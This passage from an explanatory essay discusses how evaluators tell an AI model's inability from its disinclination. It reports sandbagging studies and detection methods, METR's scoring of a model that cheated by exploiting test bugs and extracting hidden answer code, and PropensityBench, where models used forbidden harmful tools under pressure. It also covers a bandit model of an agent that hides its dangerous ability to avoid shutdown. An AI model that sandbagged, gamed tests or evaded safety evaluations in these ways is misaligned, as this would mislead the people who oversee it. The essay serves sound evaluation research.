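The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, while training raised it by 35. Taylor and colleagues warn that the larger figure could mislead an evaluator about how much Oak had been underperforming. An observer who attributed the whole training gain to disinclination would overestimate the disinclination nearly threefold. If the observer then used the post-training score in a null for the original model, the null might overstate that model's skill, and some of its inability would look like dislike.

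Some of the extra gain may come from how the blue team chose the result. It trained each model repeatedly on the same demonstration, measured the model's score at several points, and kept the point with the largest improvement. Even if training had no real effect, some scores would be higher than others by chance.

A demonstration can also teach a model how to win. Nearly every model improved dramatically at noughts and crosses after seeing one, often to almost 100%. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves. A model that had never understood the game would have improved just as much as one that had been losing on purpose.

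Demonstrations from a different task are less likely to teach the model the skill being tested, but they may also fail to bring it out. Training Oak on an example from the reasoning tasks raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its score on the security puzzles. If a model is reluctant on only one kind of task, the demonstration may have to come from that kind of task, even though it is then most likely to teach the skill as well as reveal it.

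The amount of training that a model needs gives some indication of which has happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden skill and a missing one can look the same before training, and that both can improve as training continues. They propose measuring how much useful information the model takes from the examples:

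EDL = Σ<sub>i</sub> (ℓ<sub>i</sub> − L)

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> measures, in bits, how badly the model predicts the answer to example i just before training on it, and L is the model's average on the same measure for new examples after training. The sum, called excess description length, is large if the model takes many examples to reach its final performance.

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.5 bits. One gets there after a single example, so its loss above that final level totals 1.5 bits. The other improves steadily over 400 examples, for a total of about 300 bits. Their scores are the same before and after, but the second model needed 200 times as much information, so it is more likely to have learned something new.

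A model that already has a skill may need only one example to learn what kind of answer is expected. Donoway and colleagues mention that "What is 2 + 2?" could have the answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example is enough to show a model that can do arithmetic which of these is wanted. A new skill may have many parts, and the training examples have to cover them all. If a skill has 100 equally common parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see every part at least once.

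*Bits That Count* found that revealing a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform at a comparable level, and sometimes only a single example, on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap it studied. Changes this small seem unlikely to teach a model a complicated skill.

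The number of demonstrations is only a rough guide, however. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to restore their locked models' performance on the multiple-choice exam, although the models certainly had the skill. They suggest this is because a single letter gives a model much less information than a full written answer and is easier to memorize. Donoway and colleagues add that a model often improves quickly at first because it is learning the answer format. They recommend measuring only the part of the output that contains the answer, so that learning to write "The answer is" doesn't count as learning or revealing a skill.

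Even if the model had the skill all along, the observer still doesn't know why it wasn't using it. The model that answered "a simple addition problem" had misunderstood the question, and one example corrected that. Another model might have understood the question but preferred not to answer, and the same example might have changed that too. Both would show a large gain from very little training. Such a gain makes inability a less likely explanation of the low score, but it doesn't prove disinclination.

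Some methods try to raise the score without giving the model any information about the task, so a higher score is unlikely to come from teaching it the skill. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) disabled some of the components that models use to relate parts of a text to each other. This brought out more of the hidden capability and left performance almost unchanged when the model was answering honestly. Taylor and colleagues added random noise to models' parameters and took the best score at any noise level. That score was on average 9.4% higher than the original on tasks where a model was underperforming and 3.8% higher where it wasn't, but the difference was too inconsistent to tell the two cases apart. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) notes that most work on sandbagging has tried to recover hidden skill rather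 than recognize deliberate failure from the pattern of wrong answers.

### When the model cheats

An observer also has to decide what counts as success in a capability test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced this decision in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

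METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task didn't allow. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

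| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The figure of over 270 hours is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Based on other test scores and the general trend, METR believed the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

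Suppose an observer notices that GPT-5.6 Sol never completes a certain kind of 50-hour task and wants to know whether the model is avoiding it. If the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours, it would fail more often than not even if it were indifferent to the task, so a short run of failures would need no special explanation. If the horizon is 71 hours, an indifferent model would succeed more often than not, and the observer would start to suspect reluctance. The observer's conclusion could therefore depend entirely on the scoring rule used to estimate the horizon.

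Counting cheating as failure makes sense if we want to know whether the model has shown that it can do the work honestly. But when a model takes a shortcut, we don't find out whether it could have succeeded without one. If it could have, the score and the null are both too low. Counting cheating as success makes them too high, unless the same shortcuts would also get the model into the region. For example, breaking into a system to find the answer to a test won't help with a task whose answer isn't stored anywhere.

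The observer should therefore use the same definition of success for the test and for the region. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the estimate will still be imprecise. Until there is a better test, the null for a 50-hour task would have to allow for both frequent failure and frequent success, and almost no short record could count as evidence of dislike.

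### When the model refuses

Refusals cause a similar problem. Suppose a model receives 100 tasks, refuses 40, and solves 45 of the 60 it attempts. If refusals count as failures, its score is 45%. If the evaluator leaves them out, the score is 75%. If the model had attempted everything, it might have scored anywhere between 45% and 85%, depending on how many of the refused tasks it could have solved.

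The choice matters even more when the observer combines several steps. If a region lies at the end of five such tasks in a row, an indifferent model would reach it in 1.8% of runs at a success rate of 45% per task, and in 23.7% at 75%. Counting refusals as failures builds the model's disinclination into the null as a lack of skill, which can make the disinclination undetectable.

Evaluators differ in how they score refusals. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments in text, counts refusals as failures because a simulator that refuses to answer is useless. It recorded 3,696 refusals in 32,640 attempts, all from four Claude models, and also reports those models' scores without the refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refused runs as failures in one of its two computer-security tests, but reports the refusal rate separately. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026)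 leaves refused runs out of its pass rate. *PentestEval* (2025) reruns the test when a model refuses, which made little difference because models refused only 6 times in 648 runs.

For a null, leaving refusals out is usually better than counting them as failures, but it can make a model look too capable if the model refuses the most difficult tasks more often. Repeating the refused tasks reduces this problem if the model attempts them the next time, and BioSecBench-Refusal found that refusals varied between runs. If the model keeps refusing, the observer can calculate the null twice, first assuming the model could have solved all the refused tasks and then assuming it could have solved none. If both versions support the same conclusion, the refusals don't affect it.

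It isn't always clear what counts as a refusal. Beyond Success Rate counts a message as a refusal if it contains a set phrase of apology, inability or policy and takes no action, so a model that honestly says it can't solve a puzzle could be counted as refusing. In GlobeBench, the refusals came from the provider, and the stated reasons didn't show what had triggered them, so they are weak evidence of what the models themselves preferred.

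Another approach is to measure capability with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave METR access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one. In principle, an observer could estimate skill from such a version, build the null from that estimate, and compare the ordinary model's behaviour with the null. This only works if the two versions are equally skilled, and training that removes refusals can change other things too.

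In the auditing game, the blue team trained models to comply with harmful requests. The models' refusals soon fell almost to zero, but Cedar and Oak kept underperforming, and scores on most tests got worse. Earlier studies had recovered hidden skill this way, often with training examples much closer to the tests. Taylor and colleagues also suggest that training against open refusals could teach a model to underperform without saying so. An evaluator who then saw no refusals might treat every failure as a lack of skill, and the null would again be too low.

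## Which experiments can tell inability from disinclination?

Removing a model's refusals can change both its skill and its preferences. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change one while keeping the other fixed, or find behaviour that only one of them could produce. Researchers have tried raising the reward, supplying the missing ability, comparing equally difficult tasks, and looking for patterns in wrong answers.

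### Changing the stakes

If a pupil does badly on a maths test but much better on a similar one when she is paid, she probably had some ability she didn't use the first time. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, used this idea to ask whether countries' rankings on international tests reflect effort as well as ability.

Researchers tested 10th-grade pupils at two high schools in the United States and four in Shanghai. Gneezy's 2018 registration of the trial describes a maths test of 25 questions from past editions of PISA, an international survey of pupils' skills. The researchers paid randomly chosen pupils according to their results. These pupils heard about the money just before the test, so they had no time to study for it.

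The American pupils did substantially better when they were paid, but the Shanghai pupils didn't. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, reported that a similar improvement nationwide might have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in the world in maths. So part of the Americans' usual shortfall was due to lack of effort. Ability probably mattered too, since the Shanghai pupils still got almost twice as many questions right as the paid Americans.

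The lack of change in Shanghai is harder to interpret. The pupils there may already have been trying as hard as they could, the payment may have been too small to interest them, or they may have tried harder on questions that extra effort couldn't help them solve. We also can't assume that the paid Americans' remaining mistakes were all due to inability, because a larger payment might have improved their scores further.

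School psychologists use a quicker version of this experiment, called a "can't do/won't do" assessment, to decide how to help a child who is behind in class. The child does a short worksheet, then a similar one with a small prize for beating the first score. A big improvement suggests the child needs more motivation, while little or no improvement suggests the child needs more teaching. A child who improves but is still well behind the class may need both.

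With only one child, there is no comparison group without a prize, so the second score might go up for reasons other than the prize. The first worksheet gives the child some practice. Teachers are also more likely to refer a child after an unusually bad day. Suppose a boy usually gets about 20 sums right in two minutes, but sometimes as few as 14 or as many as 26. If he takes the first worksheet on a day when he gets 14, his next score will probably be higher with or without a prize. Repeating the worksheets several times, with the prize offered only some of the time, would help rule this out.

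A prize can also fail to motivate a child who doesn't want it. Letting the child choose from several prizes makes this less likely, but some children will still dislike maths more than they want any of the prizes. The assessment would then wrongly suggest that they need more teaching.

Researchers who study apathy, for example in people with Parkinson's disease, have to account for differences in strength. If they offered everyone the same reward for squeezing a handle equally hard, weaker people would refuse more often because the squeeze would be harder for them. So they first measure each person's maximum grip force, then offer rewards for squeezing at various percentages of it. At the 60% level, someone with a maximum of 400 newtons has to produce 240, and someone with a maximum of 200 has to produce 120. If one of them refuses many more offers than the other, a difference in strength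 is no longer an obvious explanation.

This is a competence-matched comparison, and its accuracy depends on the first measurement. A person has to make an effort to show her maximum force, and an apathetic person may not bother. Suppose she could produce 400 newtons but stops at 300. The experimenter's 60% level is then 180 newtons, which is 45% of her real maximum. She will find the offers easier than intended and accept more of them, so her apathy will look milder than it is. Repeating the first measurement and encouraging people during it can reduce the error.

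A squeeze at the same percentage can also be more unpleasant for some people than for others. A person with arthritis may turn down a 60% squeeze because it hurts. That is still disinclination, but it reflects her unwillingness to bear pain and doesn't show that she cares less about the reward. Varying the reward and the force separately helps distinguish these motives. Someone who turns down small rewards even for easy squeezes probably cares little about them, while someone who turns down only hard squeezes is more likely to be avoiding the effort or the pain.

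### Supplying the ability

An experimenter can make a region easy to enter instead of giving the agent a better reason to enter it, for example by replacing a difficult door handle with a large button. If the agent knows what the button does and still stays out, its clumsiness no longer explains why.

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to dangerous skills that language models may not have yet. They gave models simulated tools that appeared to carry out a cyberattack, copy a model to other computers, or help with a biological or chemical weapon. Each tool took only one call, so a model needed no expertise to use it.

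Each of the 979 scenarios gives the model a job, a task and two tools for completing the task. One tool is safe, and the other is harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool by name and list the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, with a message saying that the model's call did not cause it. The model can then finish the task only by using the harmful tool, or it can stop trying.

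The researchers then pressure the model with a series of 12 messages. In one series, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. Others involve money, scarce resources, threats to replace the model, offers of more power, or hints that nobody is watching. The senders become more senior as the series goes on, from automated systems to executives and board members. The model has up to 12 turns after each message, and the simulation ends early if it uses the harmful tool.

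Sehwag and colleagues tested 12 models. They also ran the scenarios with an innocent-sounding name for the harmful tool, but left its function and the warnings unchanged. The table shows how often some of the models used the harmful tool.

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Up to full pressure, innocent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
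| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

These results show why inferring a model's preferences from its behavior can be misleading when it can't yet do the harm in question. When given the skill, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the harmful tool in most scenarios and o3 used it in about a tenth. How often the models used the tool had almost no relation to their general ability, as measured by a ranking based on users' votes.

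Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the differences either. When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, more than 99% of their answers were no. But renaming the tool greatly changed how often some models used it. o4-mini used it nearly four times as often when it had an innocent name, so a test with only alarming names would have overestimated how strongly o4-mini objected to harm.

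The effect of pressure is less certain than the table suggests. A model counts as having used the harmful tool if it does so at least once in a simulation. A full simulation has 13 stages, one without pressure and 12 with it. GPT-4o used the tool in 4.7% of scenarios without pressure. If it had the same 4.7% chance at every stage, it would have used the tool in 46.5% of scenarios by the end. The actual figure was 46.1%, so having more opportunities might explain nearly all of the increase.

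The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 38.7%, half the actual 77.8%, so pressure probably did affect that model. For Claude Sonnet 4 it gives 37.9%, about three times the actual figure. Perhaps a few scenarios tempted Claude immediately and the rest never did, however many chances it had. If the same was true of GPT-4o, extra opportunities would explain less of its increase. Sending some models 12 neutral reminders instead of the pressure messages would help show how much of the increase comes from pressure rather than extra opportunities.

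Giving a model the ability also doesn't show exactly what it objects to. Because the safe tool never works, the model must weigh the harm against failing at its task. A model that doesn't care much about the task has little reason to use the harmful tool, so it may seem more opposed to harm than it is. GPT-4o gave up at about half of the pressure stages, which might be because it objected strongly to the harmful tool or because it cared little about the task. Giving it similar tasks with a faulty but harmless tool would show how readily it gives up when no harm is involved.

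The harmful tool was also easier to use, because it needed no information, whereas the model often had to look up several details before calling the safe one. A model that uses tools poorly might choose the harmful one for that reason. Sehwag and colleagues also measured how competently each model used the tools, which helps to identify such cases.

### Would a model do the same with real tools?

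A model may realize the tools are simulated. A safe tool that fails every time, followed by a dozen increasingly desperate messages, might well look staged. A model that thinks nothing is at stake might use the harmful tool more freely than it would in a real office. It might also behave better than usual because it suspects someone is watching. The error could go in either direction, so we can't correct for it by simply raising or lowering the measured rate of harmful tool use.

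Real misuse also takes longer than a simulated attack, which takes one call. A real attack might take 20 steps, and even a small chance of giving up at each step would leave few attacks finished. A one-call test would then overstate how often the model does real damage, though it might correctly measure how often the model is willing to start one.

Later models that have the skill without any special tool may also have different preferences. A developer who trains a model to be better at breaking into computers may make it more willing to do so, or may train it to refuse. PropensityBench measures what 12 models, all now old, do when they have a powerful tool, and their successors might behave quite differently.

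An experimenter could test how well simulated tools predict real behaviour by using a rule that a model can break without doing much harm. For example, they could forbid the model to delete a worthless file, then compare how often it deletes the file in a simulation and on a working computer. Similar rates would make the simulated results more believable, although they wouldn't prove that simulations also predict behaviour involving weapons or large cyberattacks.

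### Holding difficulty equal

When experimenters can't give an agent an ability, they may be able to compare two tasks that require the same amount of it. If the agent does one and not the other, a lack of ability can't easily explain the difference. Arghal and colleagues applied this idea in a grid that offered GPT-OSS-20B two equally short paths to the goal, one of which contained a useless key.

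The researchers let the model see the whole grid, because when they hid parts of it, the model often retraced its steps or walked into known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, often did the same. With a partly hidden grid, the researchers would have struggled to tell a lack of interest in the goal from a failure to remember the route.

The researchers found that mirroring or rotating their ordinary grids made no significant difference to how well the model navigated. They compared 300 pairs of grids for each kind of change, and the smallest *p*-value for success or accuracy was 0.179.

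This doesn't show that the model had no favourite direction, because the accuracy score counts any move along a shortest path as correct. A model that always goes left when two paths are equally short can still have perfect accuracy, even when the grid is mirrored. So a habit of going left could still explain why the model picked up the useless key in 67.3% of runs.

The control grid, identical except that it had no key, could have ruled this out. But the published results don't include how often the model took the path where the key would have been, so we don't know how much the key mattered. If the model took that path in 50% of control runs, the key raised the rate by about 17 percentage points, but if it took the path in 67% of them, the key made no difference to the rate.

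Sampling error makes the comparison even less certain. With about 100 runs, the 95% interval around 67.3% is roughly 58% to 76%. That excludes an even split between the paths, but an even split is only a guess about what the model does without a key. If the control rate was 60%, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The moderate overlap between the routes with and without the key, 65.6% on average, doesn't settle the matter either. The model's choices were partly random, so two runs on the same grid could also differ. Suppose two runs along the same path share all their squares, and two runs along different paths share 20%. If the model ignored the key and chose between two paths with equal probability each time, the average overlap would be 60%. To interpret the 65.6%, we would need to know how much two runs without a key overlap.

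A better test would put the key on the left in half the runs and on the right in the other half. A model that goes left 67% of the time and ignores keys would pick up the key in 67% of runs when it is on the left and 33% when it is on the right, or 50% overall. A model that is attracted to keys and has no favourite side would pick it up equally often on either side.

Another of their grids provides evidence of attraction that doesn't depend on two equal paths. It had a key but no door, so picking up the key was pointless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. That percentage seems high even allowing for chance, since in an open grid at most half of the possible moves bring the model closer to any given square.

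Even then, the model may not have wanted the key. The instructions said it must pick up a key before it could open a door, and included an example grid with both. The model may have followed this rule out of habit or failed to notice there was no door. To test this, one could replace the key with an equally useless object that the instructions don't mention. If the model ignored the new object, the instructions would be a more likely explanation than a general liking for things it can pick up.

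### Harmless versions of harmful tasks

Safety researchers compare harmful tasks with equally difficult harmless ones to find out why an agent fails at the harmful ones. AgentHarm, a 2024 test, pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that call for similar steps. For example, an agent that won't write and send a threatening message might be asked to write and send a friendly one. If it does, it can evidently find the address, write the text and use the email tool.

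Suppose one agent completes 80% of the harmless tasks and 20% of the harmful ones, and another completes 25% of the harmless tasks and 20% of the harmful ones. They do the same amount of harm, but for different reasons. If the tasks are equally difficult, the first agent could have completed about 80% of the harmful tasks and held back on most of those. The second agent mostly lacked the ability, and might do far more harm if its skills improved.

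The comparison works only if the two versions are equally difficult. The harmful version may require rarer knowledge, or the model's training data may contain fewer examples of it. An agent may then do worse on it because it is harder, and an observer would mistake some of the agent's inability for reluctance. The opposite error is possible if the agent refuses some harmless tasks because they look suspicious. Its score on those tasks would then understate its skill, and its reluctance to do harm would look smaller than it is.

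Making the harmless version of a task less suspicious often means changing the task, which can widen the gap in difficulty between the two versions. A request to test the security of one's own website looks more innocent if it leaves out the difficult step of getting past a login page, but the harmful version may still need that step. An experimenter could check for a gap by giving both versions to people, or to a variant of the model that doesn't refuse. If one version is harder for them, the difference in the original model's scores doesn't measure reluctance alone.

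As in the exit game, it helps to record where each attempt ends. An agent that makes the same mistake at the same step in the harmless version too is more likely to be struggling than unwilling.

### Examining the errors

Sometimes an observer has only a set of test answers and can't change the test. The wrong answers may still show whether the agent knew the right ones. On a test with two options per question, an agent that knows nothing and guesses will get about half the questions right. On 100 questions, its chance of getting 35 or fewer right is only about 0.2%. A score that low suggests that the agent recognized many of the right answers and avoided them.

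Clinical psychologists use this reasoning to detect people who fake memory loss. They might show a patient some pictures, then show pairs of pictures and ask which one in each pair the patient saw before. Even someone with no memory of the pictures should get about half right.

This reasoning is useful because the observer doesn't need to know how good the person's memory is. It compares the person's score with the score that total ignorance would produce, and no lack of memory can explain a score far below that. A systematic misunderstanding could explain it, however, since a patient who thought the task was to point to the new picture would get nearly everything wrong. Someone trying hard on a general knowledge test could also score that low if the questions were built around popular misconceptions.

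It also misses most people who deliberately underperform. Suppose someone knows 60 of the 100 answers and guesses the rest. If she deliberately gets all 60 wrong, she will score about 20, a clearly suspicious result. If she gets only half of them wrong, she will score about 50, the same as someone who knows nothing. *Below-Chance Blindness* notes that scores below chance are rare even among people who are faking, and that clinicians get better results by combining several tests.

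More options per question leave less room to score below chance. With ten options, guessing gets about 10 out of 100 right, and only a score of 2 or lower would be as surprising as 35 out of 100 on a two-option test.

### Models that pick a letter

*Below-Chance Blindness* tested this method on three small language models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, under several instructions. One instruction was to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker models. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject produced a score significantly below chance. The lowest was 15.6%, for Llama on law.

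Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to do badly and gave the same answers as before. Llama's scores fell, in economics from 49.2% to 30.0%, but it didn't seem to be avoiding the right answers. It answered E or F on well over half of the questions, and in physics its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points on questions where the right answer was E.

When told to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% in economics and Phi 3.0%, but Llama's scores still didn't fall clearly below chance. So the absence of below-chance scores when the models were told only to underperform had different causes. Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers but didn't do so under that instruction. Llama did underperform, but may not have been able to do so by avoiding right answers.

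The options in that study were always in the same order, so Llama might have chosen E and F because of something about the answers there, not because of the letters. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by moving the last few options in each question to the front, so every answer had a new letter but the same neighbours, apart from the ones at the ends. The study used the same models and 2,000 questions.

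When instructed to underperform, Llama chose E in 51.2% of questions before the options moved and 49.9% afterwards. With the options moved, it got 72.1% right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Its normal accuracy, without the instruction, was 38.0%. This suggests that it was mainly choosing by position or letter.

The results for individual questions were less clear, and ambiguous by the test Cacioli had planned before the study. That test counted the model as following position if it kept the same letter in more than 50% of questions after the options moved. The model did so in only 37.3%. In 19.7% it followed the same answer to its new letter, and in the remaining 43.0% it did neither, often moving between E, F and G. The model had a stable overall preference for the middle letters, but the content of a question still affected which of them it chose.

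An observer who saw only Llama's overall score of 21.7% might have taken it for a weak model doing its best. The sudden preference for E would have been a warning sign, but the observer could recognize it as sudden only by comparing it with the model's ordinary answers, which a model that always underperformed on tests would not provide. Weak models can also favour certain letters when they are honestly guessing. In the first study, Phi mildly favoured J without being told to do badly.

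It's unclear how far these findings apply elsewhere. Only Llama clearly underperformed, and its preference for E was much stronger in the second study than in the first (51.2% against 31.8%), although the model and questions were the same. A larger model might be skilled enough to avoid right answers while spreading its mistakes evenly over the letters. The models were also told to do badly, so the studies show what underperformance can look like in small models but not whether any model would choose to underperform for its own reasons.

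### Patterns in a sequence of scores

The timing of an agent's successes may also reveal that it is hiding its skill. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, using a mathematical model of a safety test. An agent does 50 tasks, and evaluators score how dangerous each response is. The agent wants high scores, but if its total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. If the total stays below the threshold, they release it, and it can then be as dangerous as it likes for a further period.

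For each task, the agent chooses one of five actions. The most dangerous action scores 78.4 points on average and the safest scores 2.4. With a threshold of 1,000 points, the agent's best strategy is to take the most dangerous action for about 5 to 10 tasks and then switch to a mixture of safer ones. An agent without dangerous skills would get low scores throughout.

The observer sees only the scores and calculates how probable they are under each explanation. A score of 90 has a 75% probability if the agent took the most dangerous action and a 1% probability if it took the safest, so it is 75 times as likely in the first case. If the first five scores are all 90, they are about 2.4 billion times as likely from an agent that took the most dangerous action five times as from one that could only take the safest.

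Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences of scores from each kind of agent in each of several settings. With a threshold of 500 points, the test distinguished the agents almost perfectly, even when the agent expected to be free for an enormously long time after its release. With a threshold of 200, the test became less reliable as that expected time got longer. With a threshold of 100, it was almost useless even when the expected time was fairly short.

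The test fails at strict thresholds because the agent can't meet them if it is dangerous even once or twice. It has to take the safest action almost from the beginning, as the incapable agent does. When both explanations predict the same actions, each sequence of scores is equally likely under both, so a longer test wouldn't help. Dyer and colleagues suggest that evaluators could make hiding easier to detect by not letting the agent know how strict the threshold is or how much freedom it would have afterwards.

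The simulations also gave the observer an unusual amount of information. It knew what the agent wanted, which actions the agent could take, what threshold the agent believed in, and how an incapable agent would behave. A real agent might be moderately capable and honest, in which case its scores would fit neither explanation well. Dyer and colleagues point out that an agent that knew about the test could also change its strategy to avoid detection.

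The test is designed to find an agent that wants to be dangerous but hides it. It can't distinguish inability from a sincere dislike of doing harm, because an agent that could be dangerous but didn't want to be would take the safest action throughout and score the same as an incapable one. To tell these two apart, an experimenter would have to test the same skill on a harmless task.

### Comparing the designs

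The designs have different weaknesses, so one can sometimes make up for another. If a pupil doesn't respond to money, her wrong answers may show whether she was guessing. If a model avoids a simulated weapon, a harmless version of the task can show whether it understood how to use the tool.

| Design | What it holds fixed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change the stakes | The agent's skill, tools and knowledge | The agent may not want the reward, so a lack of response doesn't show inability |
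| Supply the ability | Access to the region, which the agent can now enter easily | The agent may behave differently with simulated tools than with real ones |
| Hold difficulty equal | The skill that the two tasks require | The tasks may differ in some hidden way, or a habit may favour one of them |
| Examine the errors | The results expected from an agent without the skill | An agent can hold back and still get the results that inability would produce |

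## When does matching on ability hide what the agent wants?

Several of these designs hold an agent's skill fixed so that an observer can attribute any remaining difference to its preferences. This works well if the skill is unrelated to what the agent wants. But people often become good at things because they like them, and stay bad at things that bore them. Giving the null baseline the same skill as the agent may therefore hide part of the agent's preference.

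### Skill that comes from caring

Suppose two programs each open 60% of doors when they start the exit game. Practice doors are always available. The eager program likes the far exit, so it practises until it opens 95% of doors. The other program doesn't care which exit it reaches and never practises. In each run, a coin toss then decides which exit a program has to try, so liking the far exit can affect arrivals only through practice.

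| Program | Doors opened | Arrivals at the far exit | Null with its current skill | Null with its starting skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 95% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 3.9% |
| Doesn't care | 60% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

A competence-matched null predicts both records exactly from each program's current skill. The observer would conclude that neither program has any preference about the far exit. Yet the eager program reaches that exit ten times as often as the other, only because it likes it.

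In this example, the preference leads to practice, practice leads to skill, and skill leads to visits. Matching on skill leaves out the part of the preference's effect that comes through skill. To see the whole effect, the observer has to compare the eager program with one that has the skill an indifferent program would have by now, which is still 60%.

If the programs choose their own exits, the preference can also directly affect which exit they try. Suppose the eager program tries the far exit in 75% of runs and so reaches it in 58.0%. That is 19.3 percentage points more than the null with the program's current skill, but 54.1 points more than the null with its starting skill. Matching on current skill hides nearly two thirds of the effect. The remaining effect also depends on the skill level the observer picks, because at 60% per door the same extra willingness to try the far exit would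 add only 1.9 points.

Everitt and colleagues' block-measuring test had a version of this problem, because a model that took little care over measuring lowered its own baseline.

### What epidemiologists call overadjustment

*Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) defines overadjustment bias as the error of adjusting for something on the causal path between a cause and its outcome. If the cause acts only along that path, adjusting typically makes its effect disappear, as it did for the eager program when a coin chose the exits.

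Schisterman and colleagues give an example from records of about 10 million births in the United States. Babies whose mothers reported smoking before pregnancy were 2.49 times as likely as other babies to die within 28 days. After adjustment for birth weight, the ratio fell to 2.03. Smoking affects growth in the womb, which affects both birth weight and survival, so the adjustment may have removed some of smoking's harm from the estimate. The drop in the ratio doesn't prove this, and they point out that a common statistical rule would have treated the same drop as a reason to adjust.

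They also show that, in a simple linear model, adjusting for an imperfect measurement of the intermediate step leaves 1/(1 + b²) of the effect, where b is how strongly the measurement tracks that step relative to its random error. If the intermediate step is skill, adjusting for a rough test with b = 1 would leave half of the preference's effect visible, and adjusting for a good test with b = 3 would leave a tenth. A more accurate skill test usually improves a null baseline, but it hides more of the preference's effect if the skill came from the preference.

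In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020) advise against adjusting for variables that carry a cause's effect to the outcome when the aim is to measure the total effect. They add that some consequences of a cause are harmless to adjust for, but that an analyst must know the causal structure to tell which ones. When matching on ability, this means knowing where the agent's skill came from.

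Matching on skill can even make a liking look like a dislike. Suppose a third program has never practised but opens 95% of doors because it learns quickly. It finds the corridor to the doors in 80% of attempts, while the eager program finds it in only 60%. If a coin chooses the exits, the quick program arrives in 31.0% of runs and the eager one in 23.2%. An observer who compares them because they open doors equally well might conclude that the eager program avoids the far exit. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that adjusting for an intermediate step can produce this kind of error, an apparent direct effect where none exists. Matching on corridor-finding as well would remove the false dislike but still wouldn't reveal the liking.

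### Sour grapes

Inability can also produce the preference. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and that he didn't want them anyway. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences that form this way adaptive preferences. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter of his 1983 book, he used them to question whether a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants. The fox would say he loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, but he thinks so only because he was sure he would never get them.

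Elster meant an unconscious process. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes it as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, and notes that his account does not address what would be good for the fox.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) cites the economist Amartya Sen's example from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows were more often malnourished. Sen's explanation is that the women were used to going without and expected less. A government that gave healthcare to whoever complained most would have favored the widowers over the widows, who needed it more.

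The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects to an adaptive preference only when it is for something that a person shouldn't prefer. Most people give up their childhood dreams of becoming a great opera singer or basketball player, often without noticing, and are better off for it. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum defends a list of opportunities that everyone should have, and accepts that many women have not wanted some of them for themselves.

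Elizabeth Barnes objects that a list like Nussbaum's will dismiss the preferences of disabled people who are happy with their lives, because it counts their lives as lacking something essential. Nussbaum's argument for the list may also be circular, because she wants people with reliable preferences to agree on it but seems to count preferences as reliable only if they favour what is on it.

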